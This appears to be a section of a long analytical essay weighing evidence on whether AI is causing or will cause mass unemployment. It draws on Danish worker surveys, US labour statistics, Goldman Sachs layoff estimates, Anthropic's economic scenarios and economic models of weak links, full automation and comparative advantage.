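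### Danish workers who use AI

Most of these studies infer the effect of AI from a person's occupation, without knowing whether that person uses it. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked workers directly. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 highly exposed occupations including accountants, office clerks, journalists and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024. Danish firms can hire and fire about as cheaply as American ones, so a drop in demand for workers should appear fairly quickly.

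After ChatGPT's release, the pay and hours of people who used chatbots changed no differently from other people's, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. The same was true of people who used a chatbot every day and of those who said it saved them more than an hour a day. Chatbot users earned more than similar colleagues who didn't use them, by 9 percent if their employer encouraged it and 4 percent if not, but they had already earned more before chatbots existed.

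In the survey, about 85 percent of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10 percent said they took more breaks. Some had new tasks, such as checking AI's output or, for teachers, detecting homework that AI had written. An employer who can fill the saved time with other work has no need to dismiss people, though the survey doesn't show how valuable that work was.

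Everyone in the survey had a job in one of the 11 occupations when Humlum and Vestergaard drew the sample in June 2024, so comparing chatbot users with non-users would miss anyone who had already lost such a job and not found another. They also compared workplaces, using records that include people who had left. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots had no unusual change in employment, hiring or departures.

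Young people's employment in exposed occupations has also declined in Denmark. But the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI, which is hard to reconcile with Hosseini and Lichtinger's finding that American firms adopting AI cut back on juniors. The findings may differ because the studies define adoption differently. Hosseini and Lichtinger looked for firms advertising for someone to build AI into their work, which is probably a bigger commitment than telling staff to use a chatbot. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that job adverts capture the use of general tools like chatbots well.

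The Danish comparison would also miss a fall in employment that affected every workplace equally. If firms without AI stopped hiring juniors because they expected to have it soon, they would look no different from firms that already used it. The records are good evidence that chatbots had little effect on employment in their first two years, but they are weak evidence about agents that can carry out long tasks, because they end before those agents were in common use.

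### What a null result can rule out

A study may find no effect because there is none or because the data are too noisy to show one. Meng and Chen calculated how much displacement could have occurred and still be consistent with the American null results.

AI still takes up little of the working day. According to Lichtenberg, a quarter of American business establishments use it, and another 28 percent expect to within six months. Gallup found that 16 percent of employees use it daily. In the surveys that Meng and Chen rely on, workers spent 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI and said it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. If employers had cut jobs in proportion to the hours saved, total employment would be only about 2 percent lower, a loss of 2 to 4 million jobs. A loss of this size would be hard to detect, because one occupation often grows several percent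 faster than another for reasons unrelated to AI.

Consider an office of 100 people who spend 5 percent of their time using AI, which adds up to the hours of five full-time workers. Each hour with AI saves about 0.36 hours, so the office saves

5 × 0.36 = 1.8 jobs' worth of time.

If the employer then employs 1.8 fewer people, Meng and Chen call this full conversion. They used their own version of the Budget Lab's comparison to check whether the survey data rule it out. The data don't, because they are compatible with a loss of up to 0.39 hours of employment per hour of AI use, or nearly two jobs in this office. Employers could therefore have converted all the saved time into job losses, and the study would still have reported no effect.

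Between early 2022 and early 2026, employment in the more exposed occupations grew about 1.3 percent more than in the less exposed ones, with a margin of error from 5.0 percent less to 7.6 percent more. On Meng and Chen's figures, full conversion would have made it grow roughly 4.6 percent less, which is just inside that margin. In a second comparison, based on work by the Stanford economist Bharat Chandar, full conversion is further inside the margin, at 0.35 against a limit of 0.45.

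None of this is evidence that full conversion happened. The best single estimate is still that exposed occupations grew slightly faster than others.

The calculation also depends on several assumptions. The most important is that the share of hours an occupation spends using AI is proportional to its observed exposure. If AI use were at least 10 percent more concentrated in the exposed occupations than this assumption implies, the data would exclude full conversion. Figures for 22 broad groups of occupations suggest that AI use is much less concentrated than assumed, which would make the null result even weaker, but they can't establish the pattern for individual occupations.

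Meng and Chen also assume that an hour of AI use has the same effect on employment in every occupation, that the people in the different surveys are comparable, and that nothing else made exposed and unexposed jobs grow at different rates. Displaced workers who move into unexposed jobs also make the gap look larger than the number of jobs lost. Meng and Chen chose some of their methods after seeing the results, and 0.39 and 0.36 are so close that other reasonable choices might have put the limit on the other side.

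The outcome could be worse than full conversion. The surveys ask workers how long they spend using AI, so they miss chatbots that answer customers with no employee involved. A call centre could cut jobs after installing such a chatbot while its remaining staff reported no AI use.

Using the Danish records, Meng and Chen calculate that if all the job losses at workplaces encouraging AI had fallen on young workers, those losses could account for at most about 36 percent of the time AI saved. This assumes that people who took up AI because their employer encouraged it saved as much time as the average user.

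Unemployment is a less sensitive measure than employment, because people don't stay unemployed for ever. Suppose AI puts 1,000 people out of work every month. Meng and Chen estimate that about 45 percent of unemployed people stop being unemployed each month, roughly half of them by finding a job and the rest by giving up the search. The number unemployed because of AI then levels off at about

1,000 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 2,200.

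After 39 months, 39,000 people have lost their jobs, but fewer than 6 percent of them are unemployed at any one time. Slow, steady job losses could therefore continue for years without raising the unemployment rate much, while a sudden wave of losses would raise it at once.

People who lose desk jobs may take longer than average to find another. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that job searches take about five weeks longer, and that workers aged 35 and over are affected most. Adding five weeks to everyone's search in the example would raise the 2,200 to about 3,400, which is still less than a tenth of those displaced.

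As AI use grows, null results will become more informative even if the surveys don't improve. If workers used AI for twice as many hours, it saved time at the same rate, and employers turned all the saved time into job cuts, a gap of about 9 percent would open between exposed and unexposed occupations, which is larger than the surveys' present margin of error.

### People the unemployment rate leaves out

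Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, yet the unemployment rate fell. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, explains that the labour force shrank by about 178,000 people that month and by a million over the year. Someone who loses a job to AI and stops looking for another would contribute to this pattern.

The unemployment rate omits people who want a job but aren't looking for one or aren't available to start. *The Employment Situation* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) counted 5.7 million of them in August, alongside 7.0 million unemployed people. Including them would raise the rate from 4.1 to about 7 percent. Only 441,000 of them were "discouraged workers", who had looked for work within the past year but given up because they believed there were no jobs for them. If AI were driving large numbers of people out of the labour force,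 the number of people omitted and the number of discouraged workers should be rising, but both changed little that month.

The labour force is shrinking at least partly because many American baby boomers retire each year and few immigrants are now arriving to replace them. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) quotes the economist Dean Baker as saying that, with net immigration near zero, an average gain of 47,000 jobs a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising. Berger doubts that the labour force is really shrinking yet.

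One way to set ageing aside is to look only at people aged 25 to 54, most of whom are too old to be students and too young to retire. In November, 80.7 percent of them had a job, the same as the month before and close to the highest level in two decades. AI is therefore unlikely to have pushed many people out of work in mid-career. But the figure leaves out people who retire early or stay on at university.

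The unemployment rate doesn't count work lost when employers cut hours instead of jobs, but there is little sign of such losses so far. In August, 4.4 million Americans were working part time because they couldn't get full-time work, 414,000 fewer than in July. The Danish records show no fall in hours among people who use AI.

The evidence on pay is less clear. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) found that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 percent lower in occupations that use AI heavily, with no detectable effect on employment. They suggest that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down wages. But the slowdown was concentrated among the lowest-paid, especially service workers, and absent among top earners. Low-paid Americans had received unusually large raises during the labour shortage after the pandemic, and the end of that shortage could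 explain much of the slowdown. Moder and Pommer found no significant difference in wages between high-risk and low-risk occupations.

### The missing desk jobs

Jobs that employers never created are the hardest to count. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if their number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, according to a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) quotes the report's explanation that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" and that employers never hired them.

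The shortfall is the gap between about 31.9 million actual jobs and the 33.4 million on the trend line. Part of it comes from job losses. Irwin and Brown report that white-collar employment has fallen by roughly 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

The 1.5 million figure depends heavily on the trend line, which assumes that the growth of 2005 to 2019 would have continued. The report names two other possible causes, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The labour force also grew faster before 2019, when fewer people were retiring and more were immigrating, and an economy adding few workers can't keep adding jobs at the old rate.

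However, a shortage of workers doesn't explain why desk jobs fell while other jobs grew. If employers wanted more analysts and couldn't find them, graduates should be finding jobs easily, but they aren't. Demand for desk workers has fallen relative to demand for others. AI is a plausible part of the cause, and the 19 percent gap in employment among young workers supports that view, but the white-collar decline began in 2023, when few firms had changed much of their work to use AI.

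The count also covers fewer than a fifth of American jobs, so it must leave out many desk workers, probably including some in hospitals, schools and government. Some of the missing jobs may have moved there. But even if AI accounted for all 1.5 million missing jobs, and each one had left somebody unemployed, the national unemployment rate would be about 4.9 percent instead of 4.0. That increase would be serious, but the rate would still be far below the 10 percent at the lower end of Amodei's forecast.

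### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

The figures that get the most attention count layoffs that employers attribute to AI. Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 of these from May 2023 to October 2026, as Lichtenberg reports. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with around 1.7 million people laid off or dismissed nationwide in an ordinary month.

The count is too low in one respect, because it includes only announced layoffs and leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Most studies of young workers found that employers had mainly hired less rather than dismissed more, so the count probably misses most of AI's effect on employment.

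It may also be too high, because companies have reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Investors may react better to hearing that AI has made 1,000 jobs unnecessary than to hearing that sales are weak or that the company hired too many people in 2021. Other companies may not mention AI because they fear bad publicity. An outsider can rarely check whether AI now does the work of the people who left.

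Even when a company sincerely attributes job cuts to AI, it can mean different things. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks announced job cuts, said in April that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, the money for those jobs was going to AI. A company that dismisses 500 people to pay for computing equipment has cut jobs because of AI, but AI may not be doing any of their work. If the investment fails, the company may have to hire again.

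The monthly figures also swing too much to measure what AI can do. Challenger's firm counted a record 38,579 cuts that employers attributed to AI in May 2026, about 40 percent of all announced cuts that month. In October it counted 1,265, the lowest of the year and 97 percent fewer than in May. A few big companies making announcements at the same time, or a change in which explanation is fashionable, would produce such a swing. Employers have since cited market and economic conditions more often than AI for their cuts in 2026.

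Goldman's economists have also tried to estimate the effect without relying on what companies say. In June they put the net loss from AI at about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries. That is about 132,000 jobs a year, or less than 0.1 percent of the labour force, which would be too few to show up in the national unemployment rate. In August they described the effect as visible in employment data but "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (Wilkins 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). In a late October memo, Goldman described the effect as spreading from technology to finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

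AI has created work too, mostly in building the data centres it runs on. Goldman estimates that since 2022, construction jobs linked to data centres have grown by 319,000 more than the normal trend. These jobs help keep the national unemployment rate down, but they end when the buildings are finished. Few displaced marketing staff or customer service agents could take one without retraining.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that Goldman expects more layoffs but considers the wave delayed, and expects employers to keep hiring and firing little for another year. Desk workers are fairly safe in such a market, but any who lose their jobs have trouble finding new ones.

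## Under what conditions mass unemployment would follow

The last premise of the argument for mass unemployment is that displaced workers will not find other jobs. Whether they will depends largely on how fast jobs disappear compared with how fast other employers hire.

### Losing work and finding it

Let s be the share of employed people who lose or leave their jobs each month and start looking for another, and f the share of unemployed people who find one. The unemployment rate stops changing when as many people find work as lose it:

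s × number employed = f × number unemployed.

Unemployment therefore settles near

s / (s + f).

If s is 1 percent and f is 25 percent, which is close to normal for the United States, the unemployment rate is 1/26, or 3.8 percent. The table shows how it changes when s rises or f falls.

| Share losing work each month | Unemployment if 25% find work each month | Unemployment if 15% find work each month |
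|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8% | 6.3% |
| 2% | 7.4% | 11.8% |

AI's measured effect on job losses is far smaller than this. About 164 million Americans have jobs, so raising s from 1 to 2 percent would mean an extra 1.6 million people losing work every month. Goldman Sachs' June estimate of the net loss from AI was 11,000 jobs a month.

Slower hiring can also raise unemployment substantially. When 25 percent of unemployed people find work each month, a search lasts four months on average. If everyone's search took five weeks longer, the delay Goldman reported for people who lose jobs to AI, the share finding work each month would fall to about 19 percent and unemployment would settle near 4.9 percent. In June 2026 there were still roughly as many job openings as unemployed people, according to Fortune, though many of those openings won't suit a former financial analyst.

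### A slow decline and a fast one

Unemployment adjusts quickly when s and f change. If s jumps to 2 percent and f drops to 15 percent, unemployment moves about nine tenths of the way to 11.8 percent within a year. It falls again once s and f recover. A single wave of layoffs therefore can't keep unemployment high for five years unless hiring stays weak or more layoffs follow.

When an occupation shrinks slowly, employers can leave jobs unfilled as people retire or resign, as they did with typists. Students choose other subjects, pay in the shrinking occupation falls behind pay elsewhere, and other employers have time to create jobs and train people. Some workers still end up worse off, but the rate at which workers lose their jobs barely rises.

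A fast decline is worse for both rates. If every insurer in a city dismisses its claims handlers in the same month, s rises, and f falls because they all apply for the same few openings. They also spend less, so waiters and shop assistants may lose their jobs too. Unemployment could therefore be much higher than in the slow decline, even if the same number of jobs were lost.

### How Anthropic's model turns tasks into unemployment

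*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) quantifies slow and fast changes up to the start of 2030. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, and McCrory is a co-author. It assigns no probabilities to its three scenarios, which show what would follow from different assumptions about AI.

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
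| Share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people or firms use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

All three start from the same estimates that, in mid-2026, AI could affect 14 percent of tasks and people used it for a tenth of that work.

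The model divides workers into a cognitive group, which holds 62.4 percent of jobs, and everyone else. Only cognitive work is exposed to AI. In the substantial scenario, AI is involved in 12 of every 100 units of work. It automates 9 of them, but 2.25 units of new human work appear, so the net loss is 6.75 units. People do the other 3 with AI's help, which frees about another 0.6 units. In total, AI frees roughly 7.4 of every 100 workers.

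The economy grows, and the freed workers spread across the human work that remains, including the cognitive work. The cognitive group keeps 62.4 − 7.4 = 55 of the remaining 92.6 units, so its eventual share of jobs is

55 ÷ 92.6 = 59.4 percent.

That is a fall of about 5 percent in cognitive jobs, much less than the 12 percent of work that AI affects. The fall between mid-2026 and 2030 is 3.9 percent, because the rest comes before or after that period.

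Unemployment arises because this movement takes time. Pay for cognitive work falls too slowly to keep everyone employed, so firms first stop replacing people who leave and then lay people off. About 0.63 percent of cognitive workers become unemployed in an ordinary month, which would let firms cut around 7 percent of jobs a year without layoffs.

The displaced workers look for jobs in both groups, but find it harder to get one outside their own. Korinek and colleagues estimate from past job changes that a worker's search in the other group is normally 17 percent as effective as a search by someone already in it. They lower this to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one, where many more people are trying to switch groups at once.

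| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | 0% | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
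| Other wages compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Mass unemployment occurs only in the extreme scenario, where the unemployment rate rises by about eight percentage points. Nearly all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so a rate of 4.0 percent in November 2026 is compatible with any of them.

The technical report's 17.9 percent unemployment among knowledge workers is easy to confuse with the 21.5 percent fall in cognitive jobs. The unemployment figure covers only people who came from cognitive jobs and have no job of any kind. Others who lost cognitive jobs have found work in the rest of the economy.

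"Knowledge workers" is also a loose label for this group, which includes everyone in sales, teaching and professional healthcare. Shop assistants and nurses therefore count as cognitive workers. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the model for general readers, gives nursing as an example of a job that displaced coders might move to, but a coder who did so would still be in the technical report's cognitive group. The model therefore can't show how many desk workers could move to less exposed jobs within the group, or how much worse than average the most exposed desk workers would do.

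### The assumptions that matter most

How quickly pay adjusts makes a huge difference. The table shows the extreme scenario again, with only this assumption changed.

| How much of the gap cognitive pay closes each year | Cognitive wages compared with no AI | Unemployment, cognitive workers | Unemployment, all workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, at once | −42.2% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| Half (the main version) | −11.5% | 17.9% | 11.9% |
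| A quarter | −2.9% | 21.7% | 13.9% |
| A tenth | +2.8% | 24.0% | 15.2% |

The same AI can therefore cause mass unemployment or almost none, depending on how quickly pay adjusts. If pay falls at once, nearly everyone keeps a job, but at a wage 42 percent lower than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that economists do not agree on the speed of adjustment. Employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, which suggests it is slow, but pay for new hires is much more flexible.

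The average wage depends heavily on how easily the economy can add capital, such as data centres. In the extreme scenario, the average wage in the main version is 9.7 percent above its level without AI, but if capital is scarce it is 9.2 percent below that level. Mediocre AI is a particular danger when capital is scarce. If the substantial scenario's AI is combined with the extreme scenario's disruption, and capital is scarce, GDP still rises by 7.2 percent, but workers' total income falls, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gain in GDP.

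Some of the model's simplifications make it too optimistic. It leaves out recessions and the jobs lost when laid-off people spend less. It assumes that robots won't advance quickly enough to threaten the physical jobs that displaced workers move into. It also assumes that anyone who changes group immediately earns the full wage there, although people who change occupation usually take a pay cut.

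Other simplifications may exaggerate unemployment. In the model, everyone who changes group becomes unemployed first, but in reality many people move straight from one job to another, and some of the adjustment happens as older workers retire and young people choose different careers. The model also leaves out any government response.

Anthropic sells AI, so it has a commercial interest in promoting a scenario in which AI raises GDP by a third. It also published the modest scenario, and the technical report lists its equations and inputs so other economists can check them. Anthropic asked outside economists to comment on a draft, but not to endorse its conclusions, and published their unresolved criticisms. Some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. Some saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already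 visible in the data.

### What the public and economists expect

To see which scenario people expect, Korinek and colleagues had the polling company Morning Consult survey 10,980 American adults in August 2026. The table paraphrases the questions about 2030.

| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| How many of eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery, will AI do as well as a skilled professional? | Six |
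| Of the tasks AI can do, what share will people regularly use it for at work? | 40% |
| How long does a suitable task take with AI, including time spent checking its work? | About a third less time |
| For each of five tasks, will AI have taken over or will workers do it with AI's help? | About half automated |
| How long will someone who loses a job to AI and has to change occupation take to find work? | About eight months |

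Before answering the last question, respondents read that a normal job search takes about three months, which may have influenced their answers. The survey didn't ask them to predict unemployment, so the researchers ran each person's answers through the model. The median result was 4.6 percent unemployment and GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI, close to the substantial scenario. Anthropic puts about 10 percent of respondents near the extreme scenario.

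People seem to expect AI to affect other people's work more than their own. Cognitive workers' answers about a list of eight tasks suggest that the median worker expects AI to handle 71 percent of knowledge work by 2030. When asked about their own working hours, they gave a median answer of 27 percent. At 27 percent, AI could affect only about 17 percent of the economy's tasks, less than in the modest scenario.

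Korinek and colleagues compare their scenarios with economists' forecasts that are mainly about growth and productivity. The modest scenario is close to estimates by Daron Acemoglu and by economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The substantial one resembles 2023 forecasts from Goldman Sachs and the consultancy McKinsey. The extreme one goes far beyond both sets of estimates and is closest to studies of what would happen if AI could do nearly everything people do.

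Unemployment would therefore reach the 10 to 20 percent that Amodei forecasts only in something like the extreme scenario. Even in the version of that scenario where pay adjusts most slowly, unemployment reaches 15.2 percent by 2030, so the top of his range would require a further shock, such as a collapse in spending. McCrory's expectation that AI won't noticeably raise unemployment by July 2027 fits all three scenarios.

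### While some tasks still need people

Growth of 15 percent a year would be unprecedented, and many economists doubt that AI can produce it while people still do some essential tasks. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to these "weak links", tasks that limit total output however well the others are done.

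Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the idea to the whole economy. Suppose a firm needs both designs and construction, and that its output is

1 ÷ (1/designs + 1/construction).

With 10 units each of design and construction, output is 5. If AI raises design to 100 units, output rises to 9.1. Unlimited design would raise output only to 10, because people can still do just 10 units of construction.

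Pay for the human task rises even faster than output. In this example, if the market is competitive and each task is paid what it adds to output, builders' total pay rises from 2.5 to 8.3 while output rises from 5 to 9.1, so construction's share of income goes from 50 to 91 percent. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for an economy in which AI can do only some essential tasks, because all workers move to the remaining tasks and are well paid there.

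Jones and Tonetti find that automation caused most past productivity growth, because it moves work from slowly improving people to fast-improving machines. They estimate that 87 percent of the productivity growth in American business since 1950 would not have happened if automation had stopped that year. However, they relied on ChatGPT to identify which tasks were automated and when, an approach they call a "heroic measurement".

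In projections that extend past patterns, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth eventually explodes, but not until around 2060. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), the large gains likewise come only after AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links.

Charles Jones also co-wrote the Anthropic scenarios, where growth reaches 15.4 percent by 2030. The two results are compatible because the scenarios take AI's speed as given, whereas Jones and Tonetti try to estimate it from the economy's past. Readers who find their slow projections convincing have reason to think the extreme scenario is unlikely.

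But weak links don't by themselves prevent unemployment, because they make the remaining human work valuable without ensuring that displaced people can do it. In the example, the builders do very well, but the designers benefit only if they can become builders. The extreme scenario also includes weak links, yet 17.9 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed in it, while pay outside cognitive work rises by a third.

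### If machines can do every task

The protection from weak links disappears if AI and robots can do all the essential work. Restrepo (2025) examines this case in *We Won't be Missed*, assuming that machines can do any job, including physical jobs, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. Restrepo has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

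He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. Producing energy and advancing science are probably bottlenecks. Hospitality, the arts and customer support may be supplementary, and he suggests academic economics may be too.

All bottleneck work is eventually automated, though people may still do some of it alongside machines. If only people did a bottleneck task, its supply would stay fixed while everything else grew, and its price would rise until automating it became worthwhile. People can keep doing supplementary work, but their pay for it is limited, because employers would automate it if people cost more than the computing needed to replace them.

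People still earn something in this economy, because computing is scarce and their work saves some of it. Suppose replacing an accountant for an hour takes computing that could otherwise produce $30 worth of goods. An hour of the accountant's work is then worth $30. If better software halves the computing required, that hour is worth $15. Restrepo assumes that the amount of computing required eventually stops falling, which keeps wages from falling below a certain level.

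But pay no longer grows with the economy. If all human work is worth 100 units of computing and the economy has another 100, workers receive half of all income. If computing grows to 9,900 units, their share falls to 1 percent, although their pay hasn't changed. Restrepo's title refers to this loss of importance. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the future he describes, output would hardly fall.

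Restrepo nevertheless concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, are much less sure. Restrepo starts from an economy with no automation, so his result doesn't show that workers would be better off than today. A zone without AI would also need land, energy and materials, and Restrepo accepts that his argument can fail if workers must compete with AI for those.

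Thompson and colleagues also doubt that this future is near. They cite a 2024 analysis which found that, for many tasks computer vision could already automate, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Progress in chips could also slow, leaving computing too expensive to replace people everywhere.

Restrepo's model has no unemployment, since pay always adjusts until everyone has work, but it does suggest what determines how quickly AI displaces workers. If computing is the limit, AI takes over tasks gradually as capacity grows, and workers have time to move. If computing is plentiful and the limit is what AI can do, each breakthrough can eliminate a whole category of work at once. A shortage of data centres would therefore give knowledge workers some protection against sudden displacement.

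### Why comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage

Comparative advantage, the usual answer to fears of full automation, leaves people with work they can sell but doesn't determine how much they earn from it.

Suppose that in an hour, an AI server can write 100 reports or 1,000 letters, while a person can write one report or 50 letters. The AI is better at both, but its lead is larger in reports. If the person spends the hour writing 50 letters, the server saves three minutes and can write five more reports, whereas the person could have written only one report in that hour.

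The person's earnings depend on the price of the server. If the server costs $400 an hour, the 50 letters the person writes in an hour are worth up to $20, because that is what the AI would cost to write them. If the server costs $2 an hour, the same letters are worth at most 10 cents. The person still has a comparative advantage in writing letters, but nobody can live on 10 cents an hour.

Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that pay could fall below what people need to survive. Automation has raised average wages over the past two centuries, but machines always left people some essential work, so this history is weak evidence against wages falling if machines left them none.

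Workers facing AI are usually compared to horses, which had far fewer jobs after cars and tractors arrived. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that people still keep horses for entertainment, but that "no iron law of economics" guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want one. *AGI will not make labor worthless* disputes the comparison, arguing that people are far from perfect substitutes for AI and, unlike horses, can own it and spend the profits on other people's services. It still accepts that comparative advantage guarantees people work but not enough to eat.

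Ownership of AI companies helps only if it is widespread. Shareholders could pay for human teachers and musicians, while people whose only asset was their labour would depend on finding such customers. The number of human jobs would then depend on how many people had money to spend and how much they cared whether a person did the work.

Very low pay can also lead to joblessness. A minimum wage of $10 an hour rules out jobs where the work is worth only $2 an hour, and people who can live on savings or benefits may turn down such low pay even where it is legal. Full automation could therefore leave most people without paid work, but the official unemployment rate could stay low if they stopped looking for jobs.
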